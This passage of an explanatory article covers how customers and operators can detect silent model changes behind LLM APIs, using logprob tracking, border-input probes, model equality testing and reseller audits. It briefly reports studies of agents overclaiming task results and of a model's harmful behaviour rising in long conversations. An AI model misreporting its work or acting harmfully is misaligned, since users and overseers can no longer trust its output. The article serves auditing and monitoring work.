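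Separate changes in separate models would be unlikely to produce the same figure, so Fronset suspects a cause in the task. It calls this an interpretation and did not establish why the scores moved. A change to the grader or the test items would fit the pattern. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash stood out because its score fell on every task measured. On the scenario task it fell by 0.13, which is 0.06 more than the shared drop. That difference is a reason to test the model again, but it is too small to show that the model got worse.

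### Releasing a change to a few users first

When operators change the model themselves, they can give the new version to a random 5% of users and leave the rest on the old one. Both groups then ask their questions in the same weeks, so seasons, news and marketing campaigns affect them equally. Because the group on the old version is so large, the small group needs only about 1,900 answers to detect a refusal rate of 3% instead of 2% with the usual 80% power, compared with 3,800 in each group if the groups were equal. The assignment has to be random because volunteers for a trial probably ask different questions from everyone else.

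Gradual release without such a comparison can make a fault harder to find. In spring 2026, three faults affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the changes reached different groups of users at different times, so together they felt like a vague decline that was hard to tell from normal variation. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from customers, so they were no use as an early test group. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before reaching more users. Such a rollout can work as an experiment only if each answer is logged with the version that produced it.

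### When the model changes the questions

All these methods treat the questions as independent of the model, but people adapt to what a model does. If users learn that an assistant won't discuss drug doses, they stop asking, and the refusal rate falls even though the model hasn't changed.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how people change their prompts when the model improves, in an experiment with 1,893 people. Participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture with either the image model DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. Those with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, and reran all the other prompts in the same period so that unannounced model changes could not affect the result. The DALL-E 2 prompts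 achieved 51% of the improvement, and the rest came from people writing differently for DALL-E 3.

A replay of old requests would therefore have missed about half of the gain. A staged release would have captured all of it, but not shown how much came from the model. An operator who runs both can estimate that share if the replay environment is accurate. The experiment involved image models and a cash bonus, so the split may be quite different for a text assistant.

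Evidence is mixed on whether people's everyday use of chatbots broadens over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that its participants brought a steadily wider range of topics to ChatGPT, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Bing Copilot users' range of tasks and subjects narrowed by roughly 10% to 30% over time.

Agents raise a different difficulty, because conditions may have changed by the time a task is replayed. A file may no longer exist, or someone may already have paid the invoice. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model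 then tried to pick the real run from each pair. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the original record helps less when the new model takes a different route. *The trace replay your new model cannot trust* (tianpan.co, 2026) adds that a replayed record gives the new model context it would have to assemble for itself in production.

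The reference model may also change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored hundreds of hosted endpoints and observed dozens of unexplained changes. If a hosted reference drifts, subtracting its results from the product's makes the product appear to have drifted in the opposite direction. Hosts also withdraw old models, and *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) discusses this problem for production systems that depend on them. As with the judge, running an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware avoids both problems. An operator that has to use a hosted reference can test it for changes with a fixed probe set, and can run the old reference and its replacement on the same requests before the old one is withdrawn.

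## How can a customer detect a change behind an API?

A customer who rents a model can check it for changes by running a probe set at regular intervals. Running a public benchmark often enough to tell when a model changed is expensive. DailyBench, a 2025 project by Jacob Phillips, ran a version of the HELM Lite benchmark on five models four times a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that the project cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. At that rate, a full year would have cost $1,825, or $365 per model. A customer who monitors dozens of endpoints therefore needs a test that uses far fewer tokens.

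### Tracking log probabilities

Suppose a model begins its answer to some prompt with "It" 50% of the time, and an update lowers this to 41%. With the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, a customer who sees only text needs about 480 answers from before the update and as many from after it to detect the difference. If the provider returns logprobs, every answer includes the probability itself, so a few requests are enough.

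The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the logprobs of the likeliest alternatives. It repeats the request several times in each of two periods. For each token $i$ it calculates the average logprob in the earlier period, $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$, and in the later one, $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all $n$ tokens that appeared:

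$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The table works through an invented example with ten requests in each period.

| First token of the answer | Average logprob before | Average logprob after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.70 | −0.90 | 0.20 |
| "The" | −1.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| "X" | −2.50 | −2.45 | 0.05 |
| "Hello" | −4.00 | −4.35 | 0.35 |
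| Average ($S$) | | | 0.20 |

Rounding effects make logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, so to interpret a value of 0.20, the customer needs to know how large $S$ gets by chance. A permutation test estimates this by repeatedly dividing the 20 requests at random and recalculating $S$. If each logprob normally varies by only about 0.02, almost no random division gives a value as high as 0.20, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

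Providers return logprobs for only the top few tokens, so an unlikely token such as "Hello" may be missing from some answers. The method then fills in the lowest logprob returned in that answer. The true value can't be higher than this, so the substitution tends to make differences look smaller.

One letter can reveal a change in how a model writes code or discusses medicine, because fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities on unrelated prompts too. The researchers tried 16 prompts with average lengths from 1.5 to 33 tokens, and the longest improved the detection score by only about 1%. But the method can miss a change that doesn't affect the first token. For example, it might not detect that a provider had made the model end its answers sooner at busy times.

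### Detecting small, known changes

The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method can detect. For each model, they made 58 altered copies by fine-tuning it, setting some of its weights to zero (pruning) or adding random noise to them. The changes range from tiny to drastic. The smallest amount of fine-tuning is a single step on one conversation, and the lightest pruning removes one weight in 1,024. The researchers used five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290 altered copies. They mixed the test prompts with real requests from other people so that the logprobs would be about as noisy as on a busy server.

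The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a method finds a larger difference between the original model and an altered copy than between two sets of outputs from the original. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Each comparison used ten outputs per prompt from each side.

| Method | Requests in one round | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
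| Logprob tracking | The letter "x", one token of output | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparing output samples (model equality testing) | 25 prompts, 50 tokens of output each | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the small benchmark overlap, so the overall scores don't firmly show which is more accurate. But the small benchmark clearly costs more, by a factor of over 2,000. Logprob tracking was also better at detecting subtle changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning had removed only one weight in 1,024. The small benchmark reached that level when about one in 16 had been removed, and the comparison of output samples when half had.

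All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. In one test model, a single step of LoRA changed the resulting weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of requests per hour, which for logprob tracking is a single request. The tests here compared ten outputs with ten others, so a customer who sends one request an hour, for $0.14 a year, has to wait about ten hours after a change to collect enough new outputs. A customer who wants an answer within the hour can send ten requests an hour for $1.40 a year.

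### Watching 189 endpoints

The researchers then used the method on real services. They sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. Every hour they calculated $S$ between two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

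This rule is very strict. A value of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so the change in the worked example, with $S$ at 0.20, would not have counted. Most of the subtle changes that the method can find in the laboratory would probably have gone unreported in the field study.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, one endpoint-year means one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each.

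| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
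| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

On average, an endpoint had one suspected change every 14 months. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host can change how it runs these models even though the published weights stay the same, so they may be less stable than customers expect. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains part of the imbalance but not all of it. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, about 0.3 per endpoint-year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, about 1.1 per endpoint-year.

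The alarm rule detected no changes on OpenAI's endpoints, although at the average rate they would have had about six. One of these endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed no detectable shift between June and December 2025. In spring 2026, the same model name returned 129 different fingerprint codes within two months. The periods differ, but this suggests that many new codes accompany changes too small for the rule to detect.

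The study had no independent record of when the providers changed something. The researchers wrote to some of them in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 were real or how many others the rule missed. A jump of 12 standard deviations is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but some of the jumps may have been harmless. On one Chutes endpoint, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Two changes were also counted twice, because the free and paid endpoints of the same model changed together.

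Most endpoints don't allow this kind of monitoring because they don't return logprobs. The researchers tested OpenRouter, a gateway that gives customers access to many providers through one API, and 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the requests more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Hourly monitoring would still be cheap at the prices in the study, but its cost would rise from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year.

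### Prompts on which two tokens tie

A customer who can see only text can make up for the missing logprobs by choosing prompts whose answers react strongly to tiny changes in the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these prompts border inputs: two or more tokens tie for the highest score, and a very small change to the model breaks the tie.

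The effect depends on temperature. If one token's score leads another's by $g$ and no other token matters, the model picks the leading token with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

The table shows what happens when an update raises the leading token's score by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tied prompt, before | Tied prompt, after | Prompt with a lead of 2, before | Prompt with a lead of 2, after |
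|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 1, the update barely changes the output for either prompt. At temperature 0.001, the tied prompt goes from an even split to nearly always giving the same token, while the ordinary prompt gives the same answer as before.

Chauvin and colleagues derive this contrast from a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change. For two tokens, their formula reduces to

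$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{T^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rate at which the lead changes as the weights change. On a tied prompt, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. When one token is clearly ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio falls to zero and small changes become undetectable.

Exact ties should almost never happen if scores can take any value, but the researchers found many. They attribute the ties to rounding and to variation between identical requests. Numerical noise therefore helps to reveal these prompts, although it makes other comparisons harder.

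#### Finding the prompts

A customer can find border inputs, prompts whose most likely first tokens are tied, without access to the model's internals. The customer sends many very short prompts, each up to three times at the lowest temperature, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, three attempts produce both 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two attempts and 87.5% for four. However, more attempts waste more requests on prompts that have no tie. If one prompt in 100 is a border input, finding one takes about 399 requests with three attempts, 400 with two and 456 with four. Three attempts need the fewest requests unless more than 75% of prompts are border inputs.

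On 131 cheap OpenRouter endpoints serving 78 models, 1,000 prompts were enough to find at least one border input on 73% of endpoints. A larger search that included reasoning models raised this to 78%. Border inputs transfer poorly between models. If a prompt was a border input for one model, its odds of being one for a different model were only 1.07 times those of any other prompt. The customer therefore has to search each endpoint separately, and probably again after every confirmed change.

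#### Comparing sets of tokens

Once the customer has a border input, the simplest test compares the set of tokens it produced during the reference period with the set it produces now. If any token appears in only one of the sets, the test reports a change. For example, if a prompt used to produce both "Yes" and "The" and now produces only "Yes", the two tokens are probably no longer tied.

Suppose the model chooses evenly among $k$ tokens and the customer takes $n_1$ samples in the reference period and $n_2$ now. If nothing has changed, then

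$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le k\,(r^{n_1} + r^{n_2}), \qquad r = 1 - 1/k$$

where $r$ is the chance that a single sample misses a given token.

If the sets have changed, and a share $q_1$ of the old tokens and $q_2$ of the new ones belong to both sets, then

$$P(\text{missed change}) \le q_1^{\,n_1}\, q_2^{\,n_2}$$

With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, the chance of missing a broken tie is negligible, at $0.5^{50}$. But the false alarm bound is 25%, because three new samples from an unchanged model are all the same token a quarter of the time. Ten new samples would lower the bound to 0.2%.

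The researchers' monitoring system, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), needs only three new samples per prompt because it combines results from five prompts. For each prompt, it measures the total variation distance between old and new samples, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the tokens' shares. If the old samples were split evenly between two tokens and all three new samples give the same one, the distance is 0.5. With an unchanged model, this happens on all five prompts about one time in 1,000, so an average distance of 0.5 is much stronger evidence of a change than the same distance on one prompt.

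On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing text-only method, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, the hardest case on the fine-tuning scale, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. Logprob tracking is slightly better where logprobs are available.

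### Watching 53 endpoints

In a field test, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 endpoints and found border inputs on 53. Once a day for 23 days, they took three samples per prompt from each of those 53 endpoints. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule.

Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight detected changes. On 29 January 2026, the host redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers who kept using the old name received the new model without changing their code. Two other detected changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suspect, but have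 not confirmed, that the other two hosts did something similar.

Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. This doesn't show that providers change models more often than they did in 2025, because the two studies watched different endpoints and used different alarm rules, and a few model retirements can make up most of the count in only 23 days.

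Both methods are harder to apply to reasoning models because they require the first token the model generates, which is part of its reasoning. Some hosts return this reasoning, but Amazon Bedrock hid it for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the search for border inputs failed. If the customer can see only the final answer, the answer's first token follows long hidden reasoning that can vary between runs. This variation makes small changes harder to detect.

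### Later methods for reading text

Two methods from 2026 work on current proprietary models without logprobs. Their designers wanted to catch dishonest relays, which are resellers that forward customers' requests to other companies' models and may substitute a cheaper one. A customer can use the same tests to compare an endpoint's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list, for instance of letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites, even when the prompt asks for a random choice. The test sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the choices with a stored record of 1,000 answers per prompt. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, gives a p-value $p_j$ for each of the $J$ prompts. The method then combines these into one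 p-value:

$$C = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right] \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan C$$

If four prompts show no evidence of a change, each with a p-value of 0.5, and the fifth has a p-value of 0.001, the combined value is 0.005. One revealing prompt is therefore enough to detect the change. A plain average of the five p-values would be 0.4, which would hide it.

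The benchmark covered 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 combinations of advertised model and substitute. For the four advertised models analysed in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and each reference record between $0.06 and $0.96. Checking GPT-6 Sol daily would cost about $13 a year. However, the benchmark replaced one model with another, which is much easier to detect than the small alterations in TinyChange. Changing the settings could also trigger an alarm even when the model stayed the same.

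*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, designed to ignore such differences. It uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the limit of a model's knowledge. The model often repeats the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models don't give. Common facts would not work because most models get them right, nor would very obscure ones, because a model's own answers vary. In the experiments, models reproduced 84% to 93% of their own recorded answers, while other models matched only 44% to 79% of them.

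KBF detected all 155 substitutions that would save a reseller money or cost about the same, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It also detected all 60 substitutions across six configurations, with no false alarms in 30 trials. With only 30 trials, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, so a customer should repeat the test after a positive result before accusing anyone. In a field test, 7 of 28 relay endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. Checking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, which is affordable after an alarm, but hourly checks would cost nearly $5,900 a year.

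### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm from any of these methods shows that an endpoint's output has changed, but not which layer behind the model name caused it. A customer can narrow down the cause by following a sensitive test with a tolerant one. If logprob tracking or B3IT raises an alarm and KBF then finds the same pattern of knowledge as before, the provider probably hasn't switched to an unrelated model. A light update or a change in the serving software could still be the cause.

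The customer can also check the token count on the bill. Providers report how many tokens each prompt contained, and for open-weight models the customer can calculate what the number should be. *AgentProv* (2026) did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found nine with a constant excess, which means that the provider had added text. The excess was 25 tokens for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 12 for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, enough for a short instruction. On five endpoints it was a single token, which is hardly enough for an instruction. With a closed model, the customer can't calculate the correct count but can record the reported count for a fixed prompt. If that count rises on the day of an alarm, added text or a new way of dividing text into tokens is a likely cause.

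Detecting a change also doesn't show whether it affects users. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models deviated from a trusted reference, both on average and in their worst runs. Neither measure was closely related to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, large occasional deviations coincided with a pass rate that fell as tasks involved more model output. In a long task, one odd output can spoil everything that follows, while in a set of separate questions it affects only one answer. Seven versions are too few to establish the pattern, but it gives operators of agents more reason to take alarms seriously than operators of simple question-answering products have.

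Some changes behind an unchanged API name seem to be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same undated API name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Something similar may have happened behind a dated name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which gpt-4o-2024-08-06 evaluated the work of an agent that adapts to feedback. In May 2026 the effect under study averaged 1.176 over eight runs, and in June it was exactly zero in all eight. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. This conclusion is too strong, because a new content filter or a fault in the harness could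 also produce eight exact zeros. An hourly record of logprobs from the same endpoint would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The customer has to test a product's own requirements to find out whether a change matters for that product. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that customers write down what the model must do, such as return valid data in a set format or refuse certain requests, and group the tests by the risk each one covers. The customer adopts a new version only if it passes every group. In a small trial across several model versions, targeted tests found failures that overall scores had missed. The tests can block a failing version when the customer chooses when to upgrade. If the provider changes the model silently, the customer can only run the tests after an alarm and switch to another model or provider if the changed model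 fails.

Terms of service can also limit testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied restrict benchmarking or forbid some competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside testing. A customer who plans to send regular probes should check these terms before starting, and especially before publishing the results.

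## Do different hosts of the same model behave alike?

Many hosts sell the same model under the same name, but their services differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of open-weight models differ in the variants they offer, the length of text they accept and their speed. Agents' results can also differ by host. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents running on the same DeepSeek model missed 61% of the "needles" they were supposed to find when Baidu hosted the model, and 42% when Novita did.

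Logprob tracking and border inputs compare an endpoint only with its own past. To detect a host that has served an altered model from the start, the customer needs to compare its outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model, or at least with those of other hosts that claim to serve the same model.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The customer sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the host and to a trusted copy, and collects several completions per prompt from each. If the host runs the same model, a completion from the host and one from the trusted copy should be as similar as two completions from the same source.

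A kernel is a function that scores how similar two texts are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two completions $y$ and $y'$ have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the similarity within each source with the similarity between them. If $p$ and $p'$ are completions from the trusted copy, and $q$ and $q'$ are completions from the host,

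$$\text{MMD} = \mathrm{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathrm{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Suppose the trusted copy answers "The room is warm" and "The room is cold", while the host answers "This room is warm" and "This room feels warm". If each word is one token, the copy's two answers match in three positions, and so do the host's. The four pairs with one answer from each source match in 3, 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 2. The MMD is therefore $3 + 3 - 2 \times 2 = 2$. It would be 0 on average if the two sources had the same distribution.

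A permutation test shows whether such a value could be due to chance, though it needs far more than four answers. The kernel compares wording rather than meaning. One extra word at the start of an answer shifts all the later words and can remove every match.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues took 25 prompts from Wikipedia and sampled ten completions of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each source. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that were quantized (stored at lower numerical precision) or watermarked (altered so that software can recognise their output). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Customers who see only text must compare characters instead of tokens. When the researchers did this, the test still detected every swap between unrelated models, and 75% of the time it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B.

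The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models. Eleven of the 31 (35%) differed from Meta's published weights. The criterion was fairly lenient, because an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no host saw the results before publication.

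Some of the differences were large. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The sample answers suggest that Perplexity's version was less varied, which a lower temperature could cause without any change to the model. An audit cost less than $1 per set of prompts. The 35% was measured in 2024, and both the models and the hosting software have changed since, so the current rate may be different.

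### Comparing each host with the others

Many customers can't run a trusted copy because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Stability Monitor, which Leshin and colleagues presented in March 2026, can instead compare hosts with one another. In each round, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests, and the embeddings of the answers form a "fingerprint" of that endpoint.

The difference between two fingerprints is their energy distance. For answers $X$ and $X'$ from one fingerprint and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other, it is

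$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathrm{E}\|X - Y\| - \mathrm{E}\|X - X'\| - \mathrm{E}\|Y - Y'\|$$

The energy distance follows the same logic as MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. Real embeddings have many dimensions, but one is enough for an example. If one host's answers lie at 1 and 2 on a line and another's at 4 and 5, the distances between hosts average 3, and the two answers from each host are 1 apart. The energy distance is then $2 \times 3 - 1 - 1 = 4$.

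The system sums these distances across all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test. It then uses e-values to accumulate evidence from successive fingerprints, so a change too small to detect in one comparison can still trigger an alarm later.

Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and making one change at a time.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
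|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Inference software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | 16-bit to 8-bit Qwen2.5-14B | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The system took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect the temperature change at one fingerprint an hour. It usually checks real endpoints every few hours, so the same change could go unnoticed for days. The paper reports no false alarm rate, although it says endpoints appeared stable before each change and again after the alarm.

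Results varied widely across commercial hosts of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. In a two-day comparison of selected hosts, each host's fingerprints were closest to others from the same host, so the answers alone were enough to identify the host.

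Requests to DeepInfra may well have reached different machines or software versions at different times, which Leshin and colleagues say can make an endpoint look permanently unstable. DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. Parasail's case had a similar cause, a hardware switch that the company confirmed in December 2025, and it shows that a repair can set off the same alarm as a change of model.

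To find outliers, the system measures each host's distance from the pooled answers of all the other hosts and divides it by the median distance. If five hosts have distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, the last host gets a score of 3.

### Why the majority can be wrong

An outlier score treats the most common behaviour as the standard. Suppose a model's maker corrects a fault in the software that formats conversations and updates its own endpoint first. Until the other hosts do the same, the only correct endpoint will have the worst score. Hosts may also share faults because they use the same serving software, quantized copy or upstream supplier, so five hosts that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

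In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put medical exam questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's official API and through three resellers. Accuracy was 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each reseller. A customer who compared all four and trusted the majority would have wrongly concluded that Google's endpoint was faulty.

A test of model identity nevertheless matched all three resellers' models to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. They could not confirm this, but it would explain how a service could run the right model and still give much worse answers.

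For an open-weight model, the best reference is the published weights, run with the maker's recommended settings. For a closed model, it is the maker's own API. The customer should collect the reference answers at the same time as the host's answers, because the maker's endpoint can change too.

### Telling harmless differences from substitution

A host's output can differ from the reference because the host quantizes the model, runs it on different software or hardware, adds a system prompt, or serves a different model. Many hosts quantize models to save memory, and customers may accept this if they know about it. But if a host charges for the full-precision model and secretly serves a quantized one, customers aren't getting what they paid for.

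Model equality testing is poor at distinguishing a substituted model from the correct model run with different prompts or settings, because it is designed to detect any difference in output distribution. Fang and colleagues, who developed the rival test based on obscure facts, set up 30 endpoints that served the correct model with different role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, and 60 that served a substitute. Model equality testing flagged 29 of the 30 endpoints with the correct model and all 60 with a substitute.

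The random-choice test that Miao and colleagues published in October 2026 has a similar weakness. They changed the settings of four models without replacing any of them. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the audits. After large changes, such as adding a long text, GPT-6 Sol passed none. The researchers tested only endpoints whose model they knew, so the study doesn't show how often commercial relays substitute models.

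Their method can also estimate which model a relay is using. In simulations with 16 known models, it identified the right substitute 99.9% of the time from ten answers to each of five prompts. However, it always picks the best match from its list. If the real substitute isn't on the list, or the relay has only added a system prompt, any model the method picks will be wrong.

Conversely, tests may miss subtle substitutions entirely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies. Accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers in earlier work had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks were little better at detecting the copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

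Cai and colleagues also simulated a host that sends only some requests to a quantized copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, model equality testing flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test rarely detected even a complete switch to the quantized copy.

Two simpler checks also fail. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family and developer, and a system prompt can instruct it to give a false name. Comparing answers word for word at temperature zero is too strict. In 100 prompts each to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, so this check would flag every host as serving a different model.

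A customer who has the weights can narrow down the cause by testing several versions of the trusted copy. If a host's answers differ from those of the 16-bit version but not from those of the 8-bit one, quantization is a likely explanation.

### Audits of resellers

Resellers, also called relays or shadow APIs, often sell access at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audits such services, as do Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues. An endpoint in the table is one model at one reseller.

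| Audit | Endpoints | Resellers | Basis of comparison | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 | 3 | Closest match in a database of known models | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 | 6 | Agreement with the reference model on obscure facts | 7 (25%) |
| Wu and colleagues, first round | 36 | 20 | Accuracy compared with the official API | 14 (39%) |

None of the samples was random, and the methods differ, so the percentages are not estimates of how common substitution is among resellers.

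#### Real Money, Fake Models

Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers. They chose three popular ones and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. To identify the models, they used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the closest answers. Eleven endpoints gave answers closest to those of a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from its answers.

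Some of these matches are implausible. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet their accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5. A model that small should have done far worse. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A reseller trying to save money would have no reason to make either switch. LLMmap may have identified the wrong model in such cases, even where the endpoint really was unusual in some way.

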